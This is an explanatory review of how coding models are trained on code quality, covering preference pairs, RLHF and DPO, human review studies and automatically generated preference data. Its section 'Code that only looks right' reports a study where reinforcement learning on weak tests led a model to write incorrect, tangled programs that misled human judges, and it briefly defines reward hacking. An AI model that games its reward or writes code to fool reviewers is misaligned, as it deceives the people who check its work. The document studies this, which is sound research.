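# Training coding models on code quality: human and automated judgements, and production data

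## What code quality is and how a model learns a preference

Coding models are large language models that write and edit computer programs. Some complete the line a programmer is typing. Others work as agents that read a codebase, run commands, edit several files and check the result. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the commercial products built on this research. It also reports that success rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose from single digits to more than 95%. A model solves an exercise when its program passes the tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer.

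Most professional programming, though, is changing existing programs. The usual unit of work is a code change (also called a "diff" or "patch"), which is a set of edits to an existing codebase. A developer who wants to add a change to the main codebase submits it as a pull request, or PR. Automated tests run on it, and other developers read the edits and comment. Then a maintainer, someone with the authority to accept or refuse changes to the project, either merges the pull request or rejects it, sometimes even when it passes every test.

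Tests are attractive for training because a computer can run them millions of times without human judgement. But they no longer separate the strongest models very well, and if nearly every model passes, the pass rate can't show which one writes better code. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real issues from open-source projects. By September 2026, the leading system solved 97% of the benchmark's tasks, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code.

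### Four dimensions of quality

Training a model to write better code requires a definition of "better". The usual starting point is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose current edition divides software product quality into nine characteristics (ISO/IEC, 2023). Kadam keeps the four that researchers can judge from source code: correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. Kadam leaves out others, such as reliability and compatibility, because they can rarely be measured on a task that involves one function or one repository.

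Kadam uses "correctness" for what the standard calls functional suitability, roughly whether the product does what its users need. Researchers measure it with tests, so the measurement is only as good as the tests. When the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests eightyfold, pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%, and the ranking of models changed. Kadam treats correctness as a control that must hold steady while another dimension improves. Without that control, replacing a program with one that does nothing could count as an improvement in security.

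Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product, according to arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software architecture. It includes naming, structure, documentation, and how far a change in one place forces changes elsewhere. It is the hardest of the four to measure. Common stand-ins count rule violations or the branches in a function's logic (cyclomatic complexity), but they are weak. In one comparison that Kadam cites, covering 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity metrics carried little information once the researchers controlled for size.

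Efficiency concerns the time, memory and other resources that a program uses. Researchers usually compare a model's program with a good human solution to the same task. On the EffiBench benchmark, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human ones. GPT-4 is an old model, but Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that efficiency did not rise with general capability, although maintainability and security did.

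Security is the absence of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Researchers look for these weaknesses with static analysers, which inspect code without running it, or by attacking the finished program. The analysers disagree a good deal; on the same generated code, one flagged 28% to 46% of programs and another 9.1% to 17%. Actual attacks give firmer evidence. On the BaxBench benchmark, they succeeded against around half of each model's *correct* programs. In Kadam's own tests, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories.

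These dimensions can conflict. A cache makes a program faster but harder to understand, and checking every input makes it safer but longer. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) treats this conflict as the central difficulty in choosing what to reward, because reinforcement learning needs a single number. Kadam avoids the problem by never adding the four dimensions together. Someone training a model rarely has that option and has to choose, deliberately or not, how much speed to give up for readability.

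### Two patches for one bug

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. An online shop's feature for exporting orders to a spreadsheet crashes whenever a price uses a comma as the decimal separator, as in "1.299,50". The checkout code already contains a helper function that reads this format. Two patches fix the crash and pass the same tests. One is 12 lines long and calls the existing helper, while the other is 60 lines long and duplicates the helper's logic inside the export feature.

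On the day of the fix, a customer could not tell the two patches apart, and we can assume they are equally fast and secure. The difference appears months later, when a developer discovers that the helper fails on refunds written in brackets and repairs it. That repair also fixes the export if the 12-line patch was used, but with the 60-line patch the export still fails on refunds until somebody remembers or finds the second copy.

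Reusing the checkout helper in the export would be a mistake if the helper rounded prices in a way that suited payments but would corrupt accounts. In this example it doesn't, so most reviewers would prefer the 12-line patch. But a reviewer who saw only the 60-line patch, without the rest of the repository, couldn't tell that it duplicates existing code.

There is some evidence that coding agents duplicate existing functionality more than people do. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. It used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour should get similar lists. It then compared every function a pull request added with every function already in the repository, excluding those that had only been moved or renamed, and kept the highest similarity for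 each pull request. These scores averaged 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. More familiar measures showed little difference. Across a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests, agents added an average of 23.78 lines per file and people added 23.01, and their complexity scores were similar.

Reviewers did not seem to mind the duplication. In the wider set, comments on agents' pull requests contained less anger and disgust, and more neutral language, than comments on people's. Huang and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. This is a guess, because an emotion classifier can't show whether anyone noticed the duplication, and this one was trained on general English, not code review. The redundancy figures come from a single repository, and similarity between two functions doesn't prove that one should have called the other. Still, the finding suggests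 a problem with training on reviewers' reactions, because the data won't include preferences that reviewers don't express.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Before any of this training, a language model has already learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text and code. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. A trainer could show it the bug report followed by the 12-line patch, making it more likely to produce similar patches. But SFT doesn't compare answers, so the example wouldn't show that the 60-line patch is worse or that the 12-line patch is better because it reuses existing code.

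A preference pair supplies the comparison by giving one request and two answers, with one answer marked as better. In this example, the request is the bug report, the chosen answer is the 12-line patch and the rejected answer is the 60-line patch. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly contrasts SFT, which adjusts the model token by token towards a fixed text, with preference training, which works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

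A pair records only who won. To turn many such results into scores, most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the 12-line patch, A, scores 1.2 and the 60-line patch, B, scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A would win roughly 69 comparisons out of 100. With equal scores the prediction would be 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it would be about 0.95.

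The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.69. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that a patch is good, since it may be the better of two bad patches. Because each comparison is between two answers to the same request, the formula also doesn't put the scores for different bugs on a common scale.

The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. But reviewers might prefer one patch to a second because it is easier to read, the second to a third because it is faster, and the third to the first because it is safer. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right for code. It seems good enough to train on, but it is likely to represent preferences poorly when the dimensions of quality conflict.

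### From scores to training

The scores come from a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a request and an answer. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the penalty is −log P(chosen beats rejected), using the natural logarithm. For the scores above, the penalty is about 0.37. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the penalty would have been about 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores harder towards the right order. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score patches that no person has compared.

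Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts this score to work. In Lambert's outline, it has three steps:

1. Train a language model to follow instructions, usually with SFT.
2. Collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them.
3. Let the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

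The model being trained is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Trainers usually penalize the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. They need some limit like this because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough for its score can raise that score without writing better code (reward hacking).

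In the third step, the policy learns from its own current output, which is called on-policy data. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training use the term more loosely, for answers generated by the version of the model that training started from. In both senses, on-policy data is useful because it reflects the model's own faults. If a model never duplicates helpers but often ignores error handling, pairs like the one in the example target a fault it doesn't have.

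A verifiable reward comes from running a check, so it doesn't need a model of anyone's opinion. For code, the check is usually a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Some systems give partial credit for the share of tests that pass. Masud and colleagues group compilers, test coverage and other analysis tools with tests, and separate them from learned scorers, whose judgements may drift as their underlying models change.

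The usual verifiable reward cannot distinguish the two patches for the shop's export feature, because both pass every test and earn 1. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward between answers to the same request, so equal rewards leave nothing to learn from, as Lambert points out for problems that a model always solves. More tests of the price format would not help, because both patches handle it correctly. The preference for the 12-line patch has to come from another source, such as a human judgement, a learned scorer, or a tool that looks for duplicated code.

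Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. It removes RLHF's separately trained reward model and the reinforcement learning loop of generating answers, scoring them and updating the policy. The DPO loss still builds in the Bradley–Terry assumption. Basic DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, which may have come from another model.

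### Two kinds of production data

People who build coding tools often hope to get preferences from "production data" instead of paying for judgements, but the term covers two things that have little in common.

Usage telemetry records what developers do with a coding tool's suggestions, such as accepting a completion, rewriting half of it, deleting it a minute later, or merging an agent's pull request. Each action at least indirectly reflects the developer's judgement of the code. One such measure is edit persistence, which is whether model-written code is still in the codebase some time later.

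Runtime telemetry records what software does after deployment. It includes logs (messages a program writes as it runs), traces (the path of one request through a system, with timings), error reports, and profiles of where a program spends its time and memory. It can also include records of what end users clicked and saw. These customers have never seen the code, but their behavior is some evidence of whether the product works. Runtime telemetry can also reveal crashes and slowdowns that no test covered, including reliability failures, which Kadam had to leave aside.

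The 60-line patch could look fine in both kinds of telemetry. If the developer accepts it and nobody changes it for a year, usage telemetry records a suggestion that lasted. The export stops crashing, so the error reports stop. Runtime telemetry might reveal a problem only after the later repair to the helper, when refunds still fail in the export. Even then, an error report would identify the line that failed but not show that it is a copy.

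The word "session" causes the same confusion on a smaller scale. To the maker of a coding agent, a session is usually a stretch of work in which a developer gives instructions, the agent edits files, and the developer corrects it. Such a session can show that the developer rejected the 60-line patch and asked for the helper instead. To the team that runs the online shop, a session is one customer's visit, which can show that the export button failed.

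## Collecting human judgements of code changes

Usage telemetry captures developers' opinions as a by-product of their work. A more direct method is to show people code changes and ask what they think. The choice of judges, what they are shown and the form their answers take determine which qualities of the code can affect the label.

### Who judges

Maintainers are the obvious people to judge maintainability because they will have to maintain the code. They know their project's conventions and often know whether a helper function already exists. But there are few of them and they are busy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four by cold email for a study in March 2026. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

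Students and paid annotators are easier to find. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired ten students of computer science and electronic engineering to judge solutions to programming puzzles. Such judges can often tell whether a short program works, but they usually know nothing about the history of a large codebase.

Ordinary users are the cheapest source of judgements, since they judge code they wanted anyway. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes through a website that attracted visitors from more than 500 internet addresses by offering free access to strong models. Users know best what they asked for, but many will never maintain the code, so their votes mostly concern how it behaves. Users also judge code when they accept or reject suggestions in a code editor, which takes even less effort.

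### What the judges see

The smallest useful view to give a reviewer is the diff. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed people two patches side by side, with a description of the security flaw and the source code of the affected functions. That can be enough to judge whether a patch fixes the flaw, but not to notice that the project already has a function for the job.

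Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. One respondent complained that duplication by AI makes a change "harder to review from within the small context of just files changed".

METR gave its maintainers the whole repository, restored to its state when the bug was still open, while BigCodeArena gives its users the running program. The better view depends on the task. A judge could tell the shop's two patches apart only by looking at the repository. But a judge comparing two versions of a new web page may be able to choose in seconds by running them, and most people would learn very little from the source code.

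### What the judges return

A choice between two answers is a preference pair, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula directly. The winner may still be bad, so BigCodeArena also lets people vote "tie" or "both bad". These votes give no winner to train on, but "both bad" keeps the less broken of two broken programs from being used as an example of a good answer.

Scores carry more information but are harder to compare between people. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers rate the quality, readability and security of code on five-point scales. Engineers may give different scores to code they consider equally good, so the analysis had to allow each engineer a personal baseline. Without that adjustment, pooled scores used for training would partly reflect how strict each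 engineer was.

A third form of answer, familiar to maintainers, is to accept a change or request more work. This judges each patch against an absolute standard instead of against another patch. But it yields a preference pair only if someone accepts one patch for a bug and requests more work on another for the same bug. If the maintainer would merge both of the shop's patches, the data won't record the preference for the shorter one.

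Asking judges to explain their choices takes more of their time but seems well worth it. When Iannone and colleagues asked 111 Master's students and 14 professionals to explain theirs, people favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw, kept the existing behaviour and looked easy to install. With these reasons, someone training a model for security could keep the choices based on the fix and set aside those based on convenience.

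### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

METR studied whether patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would also satisfy project maintainers. Two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, from a sample covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The code came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

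The maintainers worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each pull request. They could still have guessed from the style. The usual automated checks couldn't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had already passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. For each pull request, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being ready to merge.

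METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score any author could expect from these reviewers, and divided every model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores need no correction, because all the human patches pass the tests.

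Suppose that a model passes the tests on 74% of issues and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. The raw gap is 40 points. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 50%, which reduces the gap to 24 points. In METR's data, the raw gap averaged about 35 points across the five models, and the adjusted gap averaged about 24, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

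The division has a hidden assumption, which is that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. Let q be the share of a model's patches that really deserve merging. If maintainers accept 68% of those and, say, 10% of the others, then an observed rate of 34% means

0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q)

and q comes out at about 41%, not 50%. The 10% is invented, but any figure above zero pushes the answer the same way. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised patches that their project had merged years ago. That would have inflated the 68% and made the models look worse than they were.

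Reviewers refused patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A refusal can therefore reflect a real bug that the tests missed, not only poor style. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many of the failures were now on code quality alone rather than on the tests. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

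Each model in METR's study had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the complaints, so METR doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable patches. The study covers three of twelve repositories and one way of running the models. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current models. The study also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this evidence weakened further when METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release.

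### What the 68% says about noise

For anyone collecting labels, the most useful finding in the study may be that maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, though their own projects had accepted all of them before. Standards may have changed since, and the missing automated checks probably made acceptance less likely. But the maintainers also rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and put about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. They mostly agreed that the patches were close to mergeable but differed on whether that was good enough, and a yes-or-no label turns that small difference into opposite judgements.

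Suppose a maintainer would accept the shop's 12-line patch 68% of the time and the 60-line patch 34% of the time, and that the two decisions are independent. The maintainer accepts only the shorter patch with probability 0.68 × 0.66 = 0.449, and only the longer one with probability 0.34 × 0.32 = 0.109. In the remaining 44% of cases, the maintainer accepts both or neither, which produces no preference pair. Among the pairs that do result, 0.109 / (0.449 + 0.109), or about one in five, wrongly rank the longer patch above the shorter one.

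A direct comparison should waste fewer judgements than this, since the reviewer judges only the difference between two changes, not whether each is good enough. METR's data offer some reassurance about showing one person several answers to the same problem. The maintainers repeatedly reviewed different models' patches for the same issues, and METR found no sign that they grew stricter or more lenient over time.

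Human judgements are noisy even when the question has a definite answer. Wen and colleagues asked people only whether a program was correct, and let them run it. The correlation between different people's judgements was just 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Votes on running programs

BigCodeArena instead collects votes from users who can run the code. A user requests a program, such as a travel website or a small game, and two anonymous models answer. The site extracts the code from each answer, installs its dependencies and runs it in an isolated environment. It shows both results only when both are ready, so that users don't favour the faster model. The user can click through the programs, edit the code and run it again, and learns the models' names only after voting.

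Zhuo and colleagues ran the site for five months with ten models and gathered about 14,000 conversations. They dropped conversations that had fewer than two exchanges or in which no code ran, which left 4,731 votes. Fifteen volunteers with programming experience followed written guidelines, and the other users came to the site on their own. Voters could also judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability, explanation and interface design separately. Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one score, whereas a reward model would score each answer.

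An example from Zhuo and colleagues shows why it helps to run code before judging it. Two models each wrote a web page for a photo gallery, and both versions looked reasonable as source code. On screen, one was an attractive, working grid and the other was much worse. Zhuo and colleagues also cite older research in which people who hadn't run a program often misjudged whether it was correct.

BigCodeArena doesn't show how much execution changes people's votes, because it had no comparison group of voters who saw only the source code. In BigCodeReward, a benchmark built from the votes, most model judges agreed with people more often when they also received the execution results. It seems very likely that seeing the code run helps people too, at least for websites and games.

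The votes also come almost entirely from new programs, not from changes to existing ones. A user who votes for a good-looking gallery may never look at the code behind it. The votes are good labels for whether a program does what the user wanted, but I expect them to be poor labels for whether the next developer can modify it, even with an optional box for maintainability.

### What a merge decision measures besides quality

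Open-source projects' many past decisions to accept or refuse pull requests are an imperfect source of labels for code quality, because refusals of pull requests written by coding agents often have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 of these refusals by hand and found that only 35.7% had a visible technical cause, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% had other causes, and the remaining third had no identifiable cause. The share with technical causes was 47.8% for the coding agent OpenAI Codex but 24.2% for Devin, another agent, so the meaning of a refusal also depends on which agent wrote the code.

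Many pull requests go unmerged without an explanation from reviewers. Of the 600 cases in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), reviewers had abandoned 38%, while problems in the code accounted for 22%. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of its sample. The figures differ partly because the two papers categorize cases differently, but both suggest that training data should treat an unexplained rejection as a missing label. Counting it as a vote against the code would teach the model a judgement that no reviewer expressed.

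Maintainers refuse some pull requests for reasons that concern AI itself. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. The maintainers gave no reason for 439 of them. They cited the project's AI policy for 141 and the author's profile for 82, and for 117 they said only that the code looked AI-generated. By comparison, they described 64 as incorrect fixes. Two projects supplied about 42% of the cases, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

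Policies also differ between projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. One project could therefore merge a patch that another would close unread. The reviewers in this survey also wanted someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A diff doesn't show whether anyone will do this, so a model that sees only diffs can't learn to judge it.

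*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman et al.) reports that 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human's. For human code, 41% named tests as the evidence that most often settles approval, compared with 23.8% for AI code. If these answers reflect how they review, respondents might give identical patches different verdicts depending on whether they believed a human or an AI wrote them.

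It is less clear whether they would really do so, because experiments give mixed results. Butler and colleagues gave their engineers the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but the engineers gave the same code lower marks for quality, readability and security when it was labelled as a junior engineer's. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the note described AI as a person's tool, not as the author. Some may have missed the note, although comments mentioned AI four times as often when it was there.

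Iannone and colleagues found signs of a bias towards patches believed to be written by people. After people had chosen between two patches, the researchers told them that a person had written one and a model the other, when models had written both. Some people then switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that this was why, though most ignored the information. So the bias exists in some groups and not in others, and I don't think a trainer should try to estimate it and correct for it. Hiding the author's name, title and use of AI from the judges is much simpler. This takes no extra work when collecting new labels, but it is impossible with old merge decisions.

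### Code that only looks right

If people can't always tell good code from code that only looks good, a model trained on their approval may learn to write the second kind. The best-known experiment on this, by Wen and colleagues, used small models that are now long out of date.

The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and a set of competition-style problems with an average of about 34 tests each. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how they had seen people check programs, which was typically by writing two or three simple tests. The model received a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests for a problem and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

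After the model was trained with reinforcement learning on this reward, the ten students judged programs from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and had ten minutes for each program. They approved the new model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but those programs were barely more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions got wrong, the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to less effort.

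After training, the wrong programs were harder to catch. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up on reading them and relied on tests, which the programs passed. This result is particularly unwelcome for code quality, because the training made the code more popular even though it was less readable.

The experiment is strong evidence against training on weak tests, but more indirect evidence about human feedback, because the model never trained on anyone's approval. It trained on two easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing all the tests, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

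The set-up also had problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the published code cut the end off about a third of the programming problems given to the model. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded cramped code. They retrained a model only for the paper's other task, answering questions about long stories, where the cuts were far worse. With the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour no longer appeared in the training results. They didn't repeat the programming task or any of the human evaluations, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied that cutting off long inputs is common in practice.

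So the programming result stands, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Part of the mechanism is supported by an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code, and they accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex. The experiment didn't involve training, but if complexity hides mistakes from reviewers, training a model on their approval could push it towards writing complex code.

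The usual suggestion is to let judges run the code, but this helps less than one might hope if they have to think up the tests themselves. Wen's students could run everything but lacked the full set of tests. Whoever collects the labels can make up for this by running a large hidden test suite first and asking people only about the programs that pass. People can then concentrate on what tests can't measure, although the METR study shows that some bugs will still get through.

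Expert reviewers are a better answer for those remaining bugs. METR's maintainers had no ten-minute limit, and they caught functional failures in code that had passed the benchmark's tests. It is reasonable to hope that maintainers would also be hard to fool, but nobody in these studies trained a model on their approval and then checked whether it had learned to fool them.

Having several reviewers judge each change would reduce the noise. If each one picks the better patch 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%, provided their errors are independent. But reviewers can share a bias, and voting doesn't remove it. Butler and colleagues found that senior and junior reviewers marked down junior authors to a similar degree. Voting also doesn't help when a patch duplicates a helper that none of the reviewers can see. With a fixed budget,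 it probably makes sense to give one reviewer the whole repository before paying two more to look at the diff.

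## Producing preference pairs automatically

Paying reviewers works for hundreds of judgements, but preference training often uses tens of thousands. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had three developers compare each pair of short Python programs, and each comparison took a developer 7.8 minutes on average. At that rate, having three developers label each of the 62,236 pairs in the training set would have taken about 24,000 hours, or twelve years of full-time work.

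Their training pairs came instead from commits and from one model's corrections of another model's code. The other common sources are a model judge's grades and test results.

### Before and after a commit

A commit is a saved set of edits with a short message, so a project's history holds many pieces of code from before and after a change. The simplest method marks the later version as chosen and the earlier one as rejected, because developers mostly change code to improve it. But a preference pair also needs a request, which a commit doesn't contain.

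Liu, Nguyen and colleagues called their framework CodeFavor, and the part that handles commits is Commit-Instruct. It uses a large model as a critic, in three steps:

1. The critic explains what the commit changed.
2. It says whether the change clearly improves the code. If not, the commit is dropped.
3. It writes an instruction, a criterion and tidied versions of the old and new code that bring out the difference.

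In one example, a commit replaced strings such as "image/jpeg" with named constants from a shared class. The critic turned the commit into a request for a function that finds the right file converter, with maintainability as the criterion. Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits and discarded the other 8.1% of commits.

One discarded commit was meant to let a program start without an optional package. The critic called the change minor, which seems harsh. But it missed that the new code read the error message from an attribute that Python 3 removed, so the program would still have crashed under Python 3.

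A later version can be worse for more ordinary reasons too. Suppose the online shop merges the 12-line patch, then reverts it after wrongly blaming it for an outage. The revert is also a commit, and its later version is the code that crashes on "1.299,50". Or suppose the team plans to move the checkout to a separate system, so it replaces the call to the helper with a 60-line copy. That may be a sensible decision, but a model trained on the pair learns to prefer duplication without learning the reason.

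Even a correctly ordered pair may teach the model the wrong lesson. If a developer fixed a crash with a 60-line patch that includes copied code, the commit history yields a pair that correctly ranks the patch above the crashing code. A more useful pair would rank a 12-line version without the copy above the 60-line patch, but the history contains that pair only if somebody later removed the copy.

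Trainers can screen out some of these cases. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) kept only single-purpose commits that projects had merged and not reverted. *SWE-Next* (2026), which turns commits into tasks for coding agents, runs the same tests before and after each commit. A test that fails before a bug fix and passes after it confirms that the later version is better. Tests can't confirm this for a clean-up, because they should all pass on both versions.

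Commits are a good choice for a trainer who wants changes that people really made, especially to a program's structure or speed. They are less useful for correcting a particular model's habits, since the model didn't write the code.

### Critique and revision

In CodeFavor's other method, Critic-Evol, a weak model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempted 50,661 programming instructions. The 70-billion-parameter critic then looked for one significant weakness in each attempt. The prompt excluded trivial faults such as missing type hints. The critic judged 17.9% of the attempts good enough. For each of the rest, it named a criterion and wrote a better version, which gave 41,595 pairs. In one pair, the draft counted words with a hand-written loop, and the revision did the same in two lines with a standard library class.

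None of these steps runs the code, so a mistaken critique can turn a working program into a broken one, which then enters the data as the chosen answer. Critiques are often mistaken or vague. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small models to advise coding agents. In a sample of critiques, 67% of the teacher model's were both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small student model's. Advising an agent halfway through a task is probably harder than correcting a short function, but a trainer should still check a sample of revisions by hand or with tests.

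A model's judgements of its own drafts are also lenient. When the 8-billion-parameter model criticised its own drafts, it accepted 27.2% of them. CodeFavor's models trained on the resulting pairs had an average accuracy of 68.2%, down from 75.3%. Using the large model both to write and to criticise the drafts gave 73.4%. This is a difficulty for a laboratory training its strongest model, because it has no stronger model to use as the critic.

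A critic that could search the shop's repository might replace the copied logic in the 60-line patch with a call to the helper. The original and revised patches would then form the pair that the trainer wants. But the critic could also mistake the 12-line patch's dependence on the checkout code for a flaw and remove it.

Adding tests makes revision safer. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated programs together with tests and had a model revise the programs that failed for up to five rounds. The share that passed rose from 36.7% to 67.5%. Each preference pair matches the final version of a program with an earlier version that failed. The two usually share most of their lines, so the difference between them shows where the error was. Wu and colleagues then removed pairs that differed only in formatting, comments or variable names, which makes sense for teaching correctness,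 but someone training for readability would want to keep some of them.

Revision is the best of the four methods for targeting a model's own faults, because the trainer can take the drafts from that model.

### What CodeFavor's benchmark found

CodeFavor used its pairs to train models that choose the better of two programs, not models that write code. To test them, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 comparisons:

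- 660 pair a correct program with one that fails tests.
- 352 pair a fast program with a slow one, by the number of processor instructions.
- 207 pair vulnerable code with a repaired version, as judged by a static analyser.
- 145 record which of two programs developers would rather use, where three annotators didn't conflict.

The table gives the percentage of right choices. A judge that couldn't decide got half a point, so guessing would score 50%. The CodeFavor rows are for versions that explain their choice in words.

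| Judge | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average of the three | Developers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 84.9 | 74.9 | 59.7 | 73.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 68.9 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 82.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (the critic) | 55.7 | 76.0 | 96.6 | 76.1 | 63.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B with CodeFavor | 58.8 | 77.8 | 96.6 | 77.7 | 66.9 |
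| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B with CodeFavor | 57.0 | 78.7 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 64.1 |

Two small models thus slightly outscored the much larger critic that had produced their training data. Gemma had the largest relative improvement, 28.8%. About 15 of the 17 points it gained came from security, where the original model had often refused to choose. On correctness, the trained models were still not far above guessing. All these models date from 2024, so the scores matter less now than the method, which later work such as *Themis* has developed much further.

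Models also learned different things from commits and critiques. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of Mistral Nemo that answers with a single letter. It scored 79.3% on efficiency and 54.5% on correctness when trained only on commits, and 70.5% and 59.8% when trained only on critiques. Telling the models which quality to judge also helped. Without the criterion, two of them scored 13 to 18 points lower on security.

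CodePrefBench has no category for maintainability. The closest is developers' preference. CodeFavor raised Llama-3-8B's score in that category by ten points but barely changed the scores of the two models in the table. Every program is a self-contained snippet, so nothing in the benchmark resembles the choice between calling a helper function and copying its code.

The developers scored low on security mainly because they rated 73.9% of the security pairs as equally secure. The published figures imply that when they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 93% for correctness and 78% for efficiency. Some mistakes were unanimous, though. In one pair, all three developers preferred the function that lets an attacker inject extra commands.

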